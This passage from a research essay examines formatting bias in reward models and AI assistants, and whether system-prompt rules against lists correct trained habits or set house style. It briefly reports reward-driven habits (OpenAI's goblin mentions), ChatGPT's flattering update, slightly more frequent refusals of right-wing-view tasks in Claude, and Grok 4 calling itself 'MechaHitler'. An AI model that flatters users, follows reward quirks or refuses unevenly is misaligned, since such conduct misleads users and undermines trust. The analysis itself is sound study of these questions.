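Training also encourages the formatting score $f$ to rise with the number of list items or bold words, and the quality score $q$ to have no correlation with them. The formatting score captures the raters' preference for formatting, so the developer can discard it and use only the quality score. With this method, the win rate fell from 89% to 50.5% for bold and from 92.5% to 53% for lists. Accuracy dropped by about one point on chat and rose by more than four points on reasoning.

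Some methods from 2026 edit a reward model's internal signals while it scores an answer, without retraining it. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) made 500 pairs of answers with and without Markdown. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features, to find ten features that consistently responded to the Markdown. They then switched those features off. Across six reward models, accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench rose by 7.3 points on average, and overall performance held steady. Most of the features were in the earliest layers, which suggests that the models register Markdown as a surface signal before they process much of the meaning.

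Improving a reward model doesn't necessarily reduce formatting in the assistant trained with it. Shinoda and colleagues edited less than 2% of a reward model's neurons, choosing those linked to length, bold text and three other features. They then trained Google's Gemma 2 9B on the reward model's choices. To measure bold text, they counted the double asterisks that open or close it.

| Reward model used for training | Bold marks per answer, unedited | Bold marks per answer, edited |
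|---|---|---|
| None (original Gemma 2) | 14.8 | – |
| GRM | 21.2 | 20.1 |
| FsfairX | 18.6 | 18.4 |

Training with the unedited reward models increased bold text by 43% and 26%, although nobody had added biased data. The edit prevented only a small part of this increase. With FsfairX, simple length corrections worked better than the edit, reducing the number of bold marks to 15.3 or 14.2 by making the answers shorter. Longer answers also explain much of the original increase. With FsfairX, the density of bold stayed nearly the same as answers got longer, but with GRM, density rose too, by about 23%.

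Other researchers retrain graders on examples designed to expose their biases. Zhou and colleagues added wrong answers with attractive formatting, a confident tone or some other misleading feature to the training data. Averaged over nine kinds of bias, the share of correct verdicts that flipped fell from 33.3% to 12.2% in one reward model and from 31.2% to 9.3% in another. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a related method that identifies a reward model's biases and then puts them into rejected answers. The method improved three reward models' results on two bias tests, though these tests cover much more than formatting.

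All these methods leave the developer to decide when formatting should be rewarded. A reward model that scores formatted and plain versions equally in every case does not reward numbering the steps of a recipe. Removing only the unjustified part of the preference would require examples that show when formatting helps the reader, which can't be obtained by counting asterisks.

### The reward models behind commercial assistants

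None of these studies tested a reward model that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google uses to train its assistant. The reward models they did test are all open, and most are small. Their results vary too much to be used to estimate the bias of a private model. A company whose reward model resembled ArmoRM would be encouraging bold text but not lists, and one whose reward model resembled Zephyr might be discouraging bold text. The injection experiment makes guessing even harder, because a few hundred examples could give two companies' reward models different formatting biases even if the rest of their data were identical.

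Soumik's results for Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and the Gemini models come closest, since these are commercial models. If Anthropic had used a similarly simple prompt to have Claude Sonnet 4 choose between training answers, its choices would probably have favoured Markdown in technical subjects. But Soumik tested the models under his own instructions, and a company can tell a judge to ignore layout or penalise needless bullets. The studies don't establish whether any of these companies uses its chat model to judge training answers.

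Private training can also discourage formatting, as OpenAI's update to GPT-5.5 Instant probably did. Outsiders could learn much more if a developer ran its private reward model on a few hundred pairs of responses that differ only in formatting and published the score differences, along with how often its assistant used lists before and after preference training.

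## How do models format when the rule is absent, present or withdrawn?

Only Anthropic can run its private reward models, but any developer can send Claude questions through the API, without the chat app's prompt, and count the bullets in its answers. Few researchers have published such counts, and the best ones are from essays written by models. They show large differences between models, and some recent models hardly format essays. No published study appears to have tested one Claude model with and without the formatting rule from its own chat prompt, so probably nobody outside the company knows how much the rule changes the model's formatting.

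### Answers without a system prompt

*The Last Fingerprint*, by the independent researcher E. M. Freeburg, has the most useful figures. In February and March 2026, Freeburg had twelve models write 1,000-word essays on everyday topics, with no system prompt. Each model then wrote the essays again with an added instruction to use only flowing prose, without Markdown, headers, bullets, bold text or lists. The table shows the number of formatting marks (headings, list items and bold phrases together) per 1,000 words, and the number of em dashes, which Freeburg regards as a remnant of the same formatting habit.

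| Model | Formatting marks, no instruction | Formatting marks, prose only | Em dashes, no instruction | Em dashes, prose only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6.27 | 0 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.15 | 0 | 8.29 | 1.31 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6.03 | 0 | 4.16 | 4.23 |
| GPT-4o | 5.38 | 0 | 4.12 | 2.68 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 5.36 | 0.9 | 7.51 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.91 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.47 | 0 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
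| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.06 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.96 | 0 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 0 | 3.53 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 0 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Six marks in an essay could be a title and five section headings, and one mark could be the title alone. Few readers would call either over-formatted. But essays are normally written in prose, and the same models may well use far more structure when someone asks how to choose a mattress. The essay figures are therefore a low estimate of how much these models format in ordinary chat.

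The figures are also rough, since most models wrote ten essays per condition and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote three. When Freeburg retested Llama 3.1 8B using a compressed copy on a local machine, it produced about 0.5 marks per 1,000 words instead of 1.91. A difference like the one between Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.6 is probably real, but the order of the models with one or two marks per essay means little.

The low figure for Opus 4.6 weakens the argument that Anthropic's rule proves a strong formatting habit. Within weeks of Freeburg's test, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 with its ban on lists in reports and explanations. If Opus 4.7 wrote essays the way Opus 4.6 did, the ban would have removed almost nothing from them. It may have removed much more from answers to practical questions, which Freeburg didn't test.

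Models also format differently from one another outside essays. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) found clear differences in the use of bold text, headers, numbered lists and bullets, both among commercial chat models and among open ones, and less variation in the use of italics.

The header distances that Qiu and colleagues measured also give a sense of how regular these habits are. When one model answered the same question twice, the two answers differed in whether they contained a header only 8% of the time. If a model uses a header with probability $p$, two of its answers differ with probability:

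$$2p(1-p)$$

This equals 8% when $p$ is about 4% or 96%, so for a typical question, a model uses a header either almost always or almost never. Because the 8% is an average, there could still be a few questions where a model uses a header about half the time.

Qiu and colleagues found that the difference between models in their use of lists shrank by about 40% between 2024 and 2026, while the difference in headers did not clearly change. Their measure doesn't show whether the models converged on more lists or fewer, and their sample included no Claude models.

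### What the developers' guides say

Anthropic's advice to developers is indirect evidence of how Claude formats without the chat prompt. Its *Claude 4 best practices* recommended asking for flowing paragraphs to get less Markdown, on the principle that telling Claude what to do works better than telling it what to avoid.

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers the models of late 2026, keeps this advice and adds a block of text that developers can paste into their prompts. The block is meant to make the model write reports, technical explanations and other long pieces in prose. It permits simple headings, discourages bold text, and forbids lists unless the items are truly separate or the user wants a list. Anthropic would have little reason to offer this if developers were happy with the default formatting.

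For Fable 5.1, however, Anthropic tells developers to delete the block or replace it with a shorter rule, because the block can suppress structure that the content needs. Anthropic says this model uses less bold than earlier ones and is less likely to use headers or lists. In its table of what is different about each current model, Anthropic mentions formatting only for Fable 5.1 and the related Mythos 5.1.

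OpenAI made a more abrupt change. According to OpenAI documentation that a developer quotes in the forum thread *`o3` / `o4-mini` Restore Markdown Formatting*, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, avoid Markdown in the API, starting with the o1 version of 17 December 2024. To restore Markdown, developers had to put "Formatting re-enabled" on the first line of the instructions. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, the developer who opened the thread tried this and still got unformatted text. o3 seems to have lost votes in SEAL Showdown because of these plain answers.

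GPT-5 also leaves Markdown out of its final answers in the API by default. According to OpenAI's prompting guide, quoted in the forum post *FYI*, this keeps answers compatible with developers' applications that can't display Markdown. The change surprised some developers, including one who switched an app from GPT-4.1 mini to GPT-5 nano and found that code and equations now arrived as plain or inconsistent text (*Issues rendering markdown format when model was set to 'gpt-5-nano'*).

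OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* describes the newer model as "highly steerable" on format but does not state its default. The sample instructions make plain paragraphs the norm for conversation, explanations, reports and documentation, with headers, bold text and lists used "sparingly". Anthropic's chat prompts banned lists in almost the same kinds of writing for much of 2026. OpenAI presents its sample instructions as an option for developers, so they are weaker evidence of a formatting habit than the company's May 2026 promise that GPT-5.5 Instant would give fewer bullet-heavy answers.

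### Is a plain default a trained habit?

The plain answers from OpenAI's models may show that training can produce the opposite of over-formatting, but they could also result from the hidden prompt that OpenAI adds to at least some API conversations.

Developers disagree about why OpenAI's reasoning models leave out Markdown. A user in *Is it possible to enforce gpt-5 to output markdown* complains that OpenAI adds a system message to stop GPT-5 writing Markdown and provides no way to turn it off. Another, in *O3-mini emitting undocumented format markdown alternative, bad in Playground*, thinks that Markdown "somehow got turned off in training". Neither offers proof. The phrase "Formatting re-enabled" is consistent with both explanations, since the model could have learned its meaning in training or the phrase could cancel a hidden instruction. A test of GPT-5 with no system prompt may therefore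 still include a short formatting rule that the tester can't see.

The Llama 3.1 8B chat model formatted its essays less than the pretrained version did. It is a cleaner example because anyone can download it and run it without a company adding instructions. Fable 5.1 is probably another example, since Anthropic describes its lighter formatting as a tendency of the model and warns developers about it, which would be odd if a hidden instruction were responsible.

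Removing Markdown doesn't necessarily remove lists. Willison noticed that OpenAI's o3-mini was starting lines with "•" instead of Markdown's asterisk, and at first he took it for a bug. A program that counts only Markdown marks would miss such a list, although a reader would see it. OpenAI's stated reason for the plain default is about what software can display, and a line that starts with "•" looks the same in any program.

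### What a rule changes

Freeburg's second set of essays shows that one added instruction banning formatting can override a model's habits in an essay. Eleven of the twelve models, including Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, used no formatting marks, and Claude Haiku 3.5 fell from 5.36 to 0.9 marks per 1,000 words.

The same instruction changed nothing for GPT-5.4 and the larger Llama, because their essays had no formatting to begin with. Someone who saw only the instruction and the clean essays could not have told these models from Sonnet 4. Similarly, a formatting rule in a chat prompt and the app's tidy answers don't show whether the model would use bullets heavily without the rule.

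Freeburg's instruction was probably more effective than Anthropic's rules because it was absolute, it came right beside the request, and the model had to obey it only once. Anthropic's rules sit inside a long prompt, contain exceptions, and have to hold for a whole conversation. OpenAI has found that an instruction about Markdown can lose its effect over many turns. Dartmouth's *Tips for Using the GPT-5 Family of Models* passes on OpenAI's advice to repeat the instruction every three to five user messages. That advice is about getting GPT-5 to use more Markdown, but a rule against lists could fade in the same way, so a Claude user might start getting bullets late in a long chat.

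A formatting rule can also affect features it doesn't mention. Freeburg's ban didn't mention em dashes, yet Opus 4.6's use of them fell from 9.09 to 0.19 per 1,000 words, while GPT-4.1's fell only from 10.62 to 9.10. When Freeburg explicitly banned em dashes in a further test, Opus used none, but GPT-4.1 still used 3.86 per 1,000 words.

Freeburg argues that models learn from Markdown to mark boundaries between pieces of text, and that the em dash is the one such mark that is also correct in prose. On this theory, GPT-4.1 obeyed the ban on visible structure but kept writing in separate pieces. Freeburg admits that the theory is hard to test, because differences in training can explain both a high count and a low one. Human essays in the same study also ranged from 0.33 to 17.12 em dashes per 1,000 words, so a high count by itself doesn't make a text list-like. More narrowly, the study shows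 that two models can both score zero for formatting and still differ a great deal in how much their prose changed to reach that score.

### Lists without bullets

Breunig makes a similar complaint about curt, list-like paragraphs in Claude. In September 2026, he called Fable 5 and Opus 5 terrible writers because "they write in bulleted lists while actively avoiding bullets". He objects that the system prompt discouraged bullets without explaining why. This is one reader's judgement, and he gives no counts or sample answers.

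The mechanism he suggests is plausible. Suppose a model has planned an answer as five separate points, and its prompt forbids bullets. The easiest way to comply is to delete the bullets and run the points together. The reader then loses the layout that made the points easy to find, without getting the connecting words that a good paragraph would have. Giving a reason for the rule might help, because a model told that the purpose is connected explanation has to do more than delete the bullets. Anthropic advises developers to explain their instructions because, it says, Claude can generalize from the explanation.

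But the rule can't be the whole cause, because Breunig finds the same curt paragraphs in Opus 5. Since July, Anthropic's published prompt for that model had allowed lists wherever they helped with clarity. Unless the unpublished versions of the prompt were stricter, the curtness came from the model or from another instruction.

There is also evidence of compressed prose where the chat prompt doesn't apply. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns developers that after long stretches of work with tools, the model can write text that is hard to follow, including "dense arrow-chain shorthand", and suggests asking for complete sentences and spelled-out terms. The guide also says Fable 5 can write heavily structured descriptions of proposed code changes unless told otherwise. Both habits appeared in technical work, so they only partly support what Breunig noticed in chat, but they make the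 model a more likely cause than the rule.

Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's prose is in some cases denser than Fable 5's, with longer sentences and fewer paragraph breaks. These long sentences are different from the curt points that Breunig disliked. But if the ban had been the main reason for dense paragraphs, Fable 5.1 should have had fewer of them, because it has lighter formatting habits and a looser rule.

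### After Anthropic loosened the rule

Anthropic's change of September 2026 let Fable 5.1 use lists wherever they help with clarity. Nobody appears to have published counts of lists in the app's answers before and after the change. It would be hard to tell from such counts what effect the old rule had, because Anthropic changed the model on the same day, and the new model formats less by default.

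The effects of changing the model and changing the rule could cancel out. For example, Fable 5 might write 2 list items per 100 words without a rule and 0.5 under the old rule, while Fable 5.1 might write 0.5 with or without the looser rule. Users of the app would see 0.5 before and after the changes. They might conclude that the old rule had never mattered, even though it had removed three-quarters of Fable 5's list items.

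The prompt also changed in other ways that could affect layout. The request for brief answers, which Willison also noticed, could reduce the need for headers. In the copies that Breunig compares, the old rule is under a Markdown header and the new one is inside tags. This may also affect layout, because Anthropic tells developers that removing Markdown from a prompt can reduce Markdown in the output. Part of the app's prompt is unpublished, so there may be other changes that outsiders can't see.

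Better natural evidence may exist from November 2024, when Anthropic banned unrequested lists without changing the model. Anyone who saved many ordinary chats from before and after the ban could compare them. The comparison would be imperfect because Anthropic also removed an instruction to prefer concise answers in the same revision, and people's questions may have changed.

### An experiment on the rule itself

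A controlled test would avoid these problems and could be run without Anthropic's help. It would put the same questions to one model under three conditions: no system prompt, the full published prompt, and the full prompt with only its formatting rule removed. The answers without a system prompt would show the model's default formatting. Comparing the second and third conditions would show the effect of the rule, and comparing the first and third would show the effect of everything else in the prompt, such as its requests for brevity and warmth.

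Opus 4.7 would be a good subject because the prompt Anthropic published for it in April 2026 has a labelled formatting block that a tester can cut out. The rest of the prompt has to stay identical in both versions. It includes, for example, an instruction to look for tools that a tester may not have connected. That could make some answers odd, but equally so with and without the rule.

Removing the block also shortens the prompt, and any change in an instruction can slightly affect a model's behavior. A fourth condition could control for both effects by replacing the block with an unrelated rule of the same length. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026), a study of how fragile trained assistants' helpfulness is, provides suitable comparisons by testing a ban on bullets and numbered lists alongside bans on commas, colons and the word "the".

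The questions should cover the cases that Anthropic's rules treat differently, including small talk, simple facts, explanations, reports, instructions with steps, and personal troubles. None should ask for a particular format. Models are consistent in whether they use a header for a given question, so 300 questions with 5 answers each would reveal more than 30 with 50 each. The 300 questions would produce 4,500 answers across the three conditions.

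Counting is simple but has traps. Zilinskas and colleagues count a header wherever a line starts with one to six # signs and a space, a list item wherever a line starts with a bullet mark or a number, and a bold phrase wherever double asterisks enclose some text. In Python and several other programming languages, # also begins a comment, so their header pattern could mistake a commented program for a document full of headings. Qiu and colleagues avoid this by reading the Markdown structure with a parser, and they add a search for bullet characters that the parser misses, which should catch lists like those Willison saw from o3-mini. They divide by the number of words:

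$$\text{list items per 100 words} = 100 \times \frac{\text{list items}}{\text{words}}$$

A 300-word answer with 6 list items scores 2 items per 100 words. Headers and bold phrases need their own scores, since Anthropic's rules have treated them differently from lists. The share of answers with any list is also worth reporting, because a few answers with thirty bullets can raise the average so much that it describes none of the others.

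We can't tell from a count whether the formatting was excessive, so the experiment also needs a standard. Editors could receive the answers as plain text, without knowing which condition they came from, and add lists only where they think a reader would benefit. Suppose they add 0.7 list items per 100 words on average. The next table, whose numbers are also invented, shows what different explanations of the rule would then predict.

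| Explanation | No prompt | Prompt without the rule | Full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule corrects a trained habit | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| The rule sets a house style | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| The rule does both | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| The rest of the prompt does the work | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| The rule changes nothing | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

If the rule corrects a habit, the model should format well above the editors' figure without the rule and close to it once the rule is added. If the rule only reflects house style, the model should start near that figure and drop below it, because the company wants plainer answers than the editors would choose. A model that drops from 2.0 to 0.2 would support both readings, since the rule would remove the excess and then reduce formatting below the editors' figure.

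Results would probably differ by type of question, and an average over all the questions would hide this. The same model could start at 2.0 in explanations and at 0.1 in personal conversations. The ban on lists in explanations would then correct a habit, while the rule for personal conversations would change very little.

The experiment could test Breunig's complaint with little extra work. If the rule makes Claude turn lists into paragraphs, paragraphs written under the full prompt should contain more short, disconnected sentences than paragraphs written without the rule. Readers who don't know which prompt was used should also find them harder to follow. If the paragraphs are equally curt in both conditions, the rule isn't the cause of the curtness.

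Testing the change from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 requires a slightly larger design, in which each model answers the same questions under the old rule and the new one, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. If Fable 5 writes 0.5 list items per 100 words under the old rule and 1.6 under the new one, the old rule was reducing its use of lists. If Fable 5.1 writes about 0.5 under either rule, Anthropic could loosen the rule without making lists more common in the app.

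## Do the rules correct a trained habit or set a house style?

Until someone runs such an experiment, the best evidence on why companies write these rules comes from the people who write the prompts. Amanda Askell, an Anthropic researcher who has helped write Claude's system prompt, has said that prompts both correct faults left over from training and adjust Claude to people's preferences. Her public explanations of the prompt don't cover the ban on lists, so readers have had to infer the reason for it.

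### What a prompt writer has said

Askell explained the Claude 3 prompt line by line in March 2024, in a thread that Carrigan (2024) reproduced in *What makes Claude Claude?* She said Anthropic uses a system prompt to supply live information, such as the date, and to "tweak behaviors until the next finetune", meaning the next round of training.

She then commented on eight parts of the prompt, and five of her comments describe behavior Anthropic didn't want. Claude rambled on simple questions, refused tasks involving right-wing views slightly more often than those involving left-wing views, overlooked harmful stereotypes of majority groups, and talked about its prompt at every opportunity. The fifth problem was a side effect of the prompt's instruction against partisan refusals, which could make Claude treat both sides as reasonable even on questions outside the range of mainstream opinion.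 Anthropic added another instruction to offset this.

Two of the other comments cover facts such as the date. The last covers both Claude's general helpfulness and the prompt's only formatting instruction, to use Markdown for code. Askell called that part of the prompt self-explanatory. Most of the prompt's instructions about behaviour were corrections, but the formatting instruction was a simple preference.

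Askell gave a clear example of a rule against a trained habit in November 2024, the month Anthropic added its ban on lists to the Sonnet 3.5 prompt. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Fridman asked her why Anthropic had deleted the instruction not to begin replies with "Certainly". She answered that Claude had picked up the habit during training. She had listed several such words because Claude would otherwise switch to another one. Anthropic later improved the model and no longer needed the instruction. It appeared in the published archive for about four months at most.

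She also cautioned against taking the wording of a prompt literally. She sometimes wrote "never" in capital letters when she only wanted Claude to slip a couple of percent of the time instead of 20 or 30. A flat ban on lists may likewise mean that Anthropic wanted far fewer of them, not none.

In advice Willison quotes in *7 posts tagged “amanda-askell”*, Askell tells prompt writers to begin with tests. They collect messages for which the model's default behaviour "isn't what you want", find a prompt that fixes them, look for cases where the new prompt causes problems, and repeat with more messages. If Anthropic wrote the list ban this way, someone had already seen Claude produce lists where they wanted sentences. But Claude would fail the test whether those lists were a fault or simply not to Anthropic's taste.

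### Rules whose cause is known

In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI traces the origin of one prompt rule in unusual detail, the Codex instruction never to mention goblins, pigeons and various other creatures unless they are relevant. The company first noticed the habit after it launched GPT-5.1, when use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%.

Months later, OpenAI found that "Nerdy", a personality users could choose, accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as ChatGPT's other responses.

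OpenAI then compared answers with and without creature words that the model had written for the same task during training. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. Although OpenAI had applied this reward only under the Nerdy instructions, mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion in answers written without those instructions. OpenAI also found many creature words in the sample answers it had used to train GPT-5.5, and it thinks reusing the model's own answers in training helped spread the habit.

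GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause of the goblin mentions. Employees noticed them while testing the model in Codex, and OpenAI added the rule as a stopgap. Someone who read only the rule could have guessed correctly that GPT-5.5 talked too much about goblins, but could hardly have guessed that the cause was a reward for a different ChatGPT setting.

Other rules have causes outside training. Willison records in *54 posts tagged "system-prompts"* that in July 2025, Grok 4 searched the web when asked its surname, found a viral meme, and called itself "MechaHitler". When users asked for its opinion, it searched for what Elon Musk or xAI had said. xAI changed the prompt so that Grok would rely on its own analysis and distrust web sources about its identity. Training may have inclined Grok to search, but the surname came from the web.

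The instructions for OpenAI's study mode are closer to a house style. OpenAI wrote them with teachers and other education specialists so that ChatGPT would guide students with questions instead of doing their work. Ordinary ChatGPT answers questions directly, and most users want it to, so the instructions change a default that OpenAI has no reason to consider a fault.

| Rule | Had the model behaved this way? | Where the behaviour came from |
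|---|---|---|
| Claude: don't open with "Certainly" | Yes | Training |
| Claude 3: don't imply that both sides are reasonable | Yes | Another line in the prompt |
| Codex: don't mention goblins | Yes | A reward meant for another setting, then recycled answers |
| Grok 4: distrust web sources about its identity | Yes | A web search that found a meme |
| ChatGPT study mode: don't do the student's work | Probably, as normal behaviour | The usual job of an assistant |

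These cases suggest that a rule against some behaviour is fairly good evidence that the model had behaved that way, but poor evidence of why. The evidence of past behaviour is probably weaker than these cases make it look, because companies are more likely to explain a rule that has a story behind it than one that reflects a style preference.

### Prompts as records of past faults

Willison compares prompts to warning signs, and reading them that way has been right at least once. In August 2024, he took the instruction against "Certainly" as a clear hint that Anthropic was trying to correct an annoying habit (*Anthropic Release Notes*). Askell confirmed this three months later.

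The same prompt contains a rule that fits the comparison less well. Anthropic told Claude to behave as if it were completely face blind and never to identify anyone in a photograph by their features. Willison wondered whether Claude might be better at recognizing faces through the API. If so, Anthropic was restricting something the model could do well, presumably for privacy.

Willison noticed that the Claude 4 prompt discouraged lists in three places. The repetition is some evidence of a habit that is hard to correct, since a writer who saw one instruction work would have little reason to add two more. But duplicates also build up in long prompts when several people edit them over several versions.

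Breunig (2025), in *Claude's System Prompt Changes Reveal Anthropic's Priorities*, calls many of these rules hotfixes, meaning quick repairs that keep a product working until a proper one is ready. He expects a hotfix to disappear once Anthropic has trained the next model to behave better. All the hotfixes he had identified in the Claude 3.7 prompt were gone from the Claude 4 prompt, and Claude 4 now counted the letters in "strawberry" correctly. The publisher O'Reilly reprinted this post together with an earlier one, so Breunig's O'Reilly article isn't independent support for his account.

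Breunig infers that Anthropic had almost certainly trained these faults away. Willison's test of the altered riddle is evidence against this, because Claude Sonnet 4 still got the riddle wrong when he restored the old hint to the prompt. Anthropic may have deleted that hint because it had stopped helping.

A company may also remove a rule just to shorten its prompt. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* quotes Tariq Shihipar, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, who says that the Fable 5 generation of models "want a smaller system prompt". He says Anthropic now prefers to steer these models with context instead of hard prohibitions. An 80 percent cut could remove rules against habits that the model still has.

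Anthropic may even add a rule because of another company's model. Claude 4's prompt included a new instruction not to start a reply by praising the question. Breunig thinks Anthropic added it because an OpenAI update about a month earlier had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. Willison sees it as an attempt to restrain a natural tendency of language models. Anthropic could similarly have written a rule on lists in response to complaints about chatbots in general, without measuring how often Claude used lists.

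### The case for a trained habit

The rules may correct a habit Claude learned in training from graders that preferred formatted answers. Human voters somewhat favour such answers, and many reward models and AI judges favour them strongly. But outsiders don't know which graders Anthropic used for Claude or what it asked them to reward, which weakens the argument.

Anthropic's description of part of its training makes this harder to guess. In its character training, introduced with Claude 3, Claude writes several answers to a message and ranks them by how well they fit a desired trait, such as curiosity. A preference model then learns from the rankings. If the trait is curiosity, that model might give bullet points no weight or might score them lower. But Askell told Fridman that Claude's training also used human preference data.

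The next step in the argument is that training turns a mild preference into a strong habit. Experiments on small open models support this well, because lists and bold text became much more common even when nobody was trying to increase them. But these experiments show what happens when a developer doesn't intervene, and a commercial developer who notices too many bullets can change the reward or filter the data, as OpenAI did to reduce its models' mentions of goblins.

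A company might restrict formatting because training had produced too much of it, but Anthropic's rules do so even for a model without that excess. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 tends to use too little formatting, yet the chat prompt still limits formatting to the minimum and forbids it altogether in personal chats.

The loosening of the rule is better evidence of a trained habit than the rule itself. Anthropic dropped the ban on lists in reports for Fable 5.1, which uses fewer lists by default, as one would expect if the ban had been correcting a habit. But Anthropic had already dropped the ban for Opus 5 without describing any similar change in that model's formatting, so the company may simply have decided that the ban went too far. Askell warned in the interview that pushing a model away from one kind of error leads it to make another kind, which users may dislike more.

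The last support for this reading is the wording of the rules. "Over-formatting" and "excessive bolded text" both name an excess, though a company can warn against an excess it has never seen, just as an employer can forbid excessive personal calls on someone's first day. The Codex rule against mentioning pigeons is much stronger evidence because it is so specific. Nobody would think to write it unless the model had already brought up pigeons. The most specific of Claude's formatting rules is the one against bullet points in refusals, and it is fairly likely that someone at Anthropic had seen a bulleted refusal and disliked it.

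Together, these steps make a trained habit plausible for Claude. The strongest piece of evidence is Anthropic's statement that its earlier models overused bullets and bold in chat. That statement doesn't depend on votes or on the wording of a prompt.

### The case for house style

Companies have preferences about layout whether or not their models have a formatting bias. OpenAI, for example, made Markdown the default for typed answers and offers ChatGPT users a setting for more of it. This doesn't show how Claude behaves, but it makes it more plausible that a company would write a formatting rule for a model without such a bias, so the rule is weaker evidence of one.

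The reasons Anthropic gives for its rules on personal chats and refusals also concern tone. Such reasons explain why Anthropic dislikes a behaviour, but they don't show whether the model has a habit of it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026) tells Claude to avoid "honestly" and "genuinely" because such words seem insincere. That reason is also about tone, yet Willison says the instruction addresses a common complaint about Claude's style, and Breunig treats it as a hotfix for a word the model overused.

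Anthropic's advice to developers who use Fable 5.1 is better evidence for house style. It suggests replacing old anti-formatting rules with a short text that allows lists where they help, but the text ends by asking for plain prose in "conversational, personal, or emotional exchanges". A model that rarely uses lists or bold text would have little excess to correct there. Anthropic may have added this request to limit the effect of the sentence that allows lists, much as it once added an instruction to Claude 3's prompt to offset another. Either way, the request describes how Anthropic thinks an assistant should write in a personal conversation.

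The rules vary from one product to another, which gives some support to the house-style reading. Anthropic's chat prompt doesn't apply to the API, and OpenAI wants less structure in speech than on a screen. Supporters can argue that if heavy formatting were a fault in the model, it would be a fault in every product. This argument is weaker than it seems, because Anthropic also gave API developers a block of text for reducing Markdown and let them decide whether to use it.

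Askell told Fridman that anything a system prompt achieves can also be trained into the model. If Anthropic had thought that nobody wanted so many lists, it would have had a good reason to train them out for every customer. It may have kept the ban in the app's prompt because developers had legitimate uses for lists that people chatting in the app did not, or because it had tried to train the habit away and hadn't fully succeeded.

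In November 2025 Anthropic added the same passage to the prompts for Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, telling Claude that it deserves respect and needn't apologize to people who are needlessly rude. A shared instruction looks more like company policy than a fix for one model, and the formatting rules also reuse the same sentences across models. However, models from one company share training data and methods, so they may well share a tendency to use bullets too.

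### What the long life of Claude's rule shows

The ban on lists has lasted two years in various forms, much longer than a typical hotfix. Anthropic kept the instructions against lists when it removed the other hotfixes that Breunig had identified in the Claude 3.7 prompt. The version for reports and explanations was already in the Claude 4 prompt of May 2025 and is still in the Opus 4.7 prompt.

On Breunig's account, a rule that survives this many rounds of training either addresses a habit that training can't easily remove or was never a hotfix. A settled house style would last just as long. A calculation with invented numbers shows how little the rule's age helps distinguish a trained habit from a house style. It treats the two explanations as exclusive, although a rule can have more than one purpose.

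| Explanation | Belief before | Chance that the rule lasts | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A habit that the next round of training removes | 40% | 10% | 7.7% |
| A habit that resists training | 20% | 80% | 30.8% |
| House style | 40% | 80% | 61.5% |

The last column is the product of the first two numbers in each row, divided by 0.52, the sum of the three products. The rule's age nearly rules out an easily fixed habit. House style remains twice as likely as a stubborn habit. The probability of a trained habit of either kind falls from 60% to 38.5%, so someone who cites the rule's age as proof of a trained habit may be citing evidence against one.

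Even this shift depends on Anthropic deleting rules that it no longer needs. If staff often copy old text into new prompts, a rule might have a 60% chance of lasting after training has removed the habit. The three probabilities would then be 33%, 22% and 44%, and the probability of some trained habit would fall only from 60% to 56%. The broken sentence that survived from the Claude 4 prompt to the April 2026 prompt for Opus 4.7 suggests that staff do copy old text.

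Anthropic expects some instructions to stay in prompts after they are no longer needed, and *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* advises developers to review what they wrote for earlier models. The list of behavioural differences at the start of the guide doesn't include formatting. Fable 5.1's lighter formatting may have carried over, or Anthropic may no longer have thought formatting worth a section.

Breunig suggests that a better test of the new rule against "honestly" is whether it is still in the next generation's system prompt. The test works best when a rule disappears and someone checks the model without it, as Willison did with the strawberry question. If the habit is gone too, that supports the hotfix account. If the rule stays, it could still be either a hotfix or a house style.

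### How much one rule should change a reader's mind

The weight of a rule as evidence depends on how much more often companies write such rules for models that over-format than for models that don't. Let $H$ stand for the claim that a model over-formats without the rule, and $R$ for the fact that its prompt contains the rule. Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for updating a belief, gives:

$$\frac{P(H \mid R)}{P(\text{not } H \mid R)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(R \mid H)}{P(R \mid \text{not } H)}$$

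The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a company whose model over-formats has only a 50% chance of putting a rule against it in the prompt, because it might retrain the model instead, as OpenAI probably did with GPT-5.5 Instant. Suppose also that a company whose model formats sensibly has a 20% chance of writing the same rule, as a matter of style or as a precaution. The likelihood ratio is then 50/20, or 2.5. For a reader who starts with even odds, seeing the rule raises the probability that the model over-formats from 50% to 2.5/3.5, or 71%.

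That is a real change of mind, but it depends heavily on the 20%. The next table changes only that number.

| Chance of the rule if the model over-formats | Chance of the rule if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 50 | 98% |
| 50% | 5% | 10 | 91% |
| 50% | 20% | 2.5 | 71% |
| 50% | 40% | 1.25 | 56% |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 50% |

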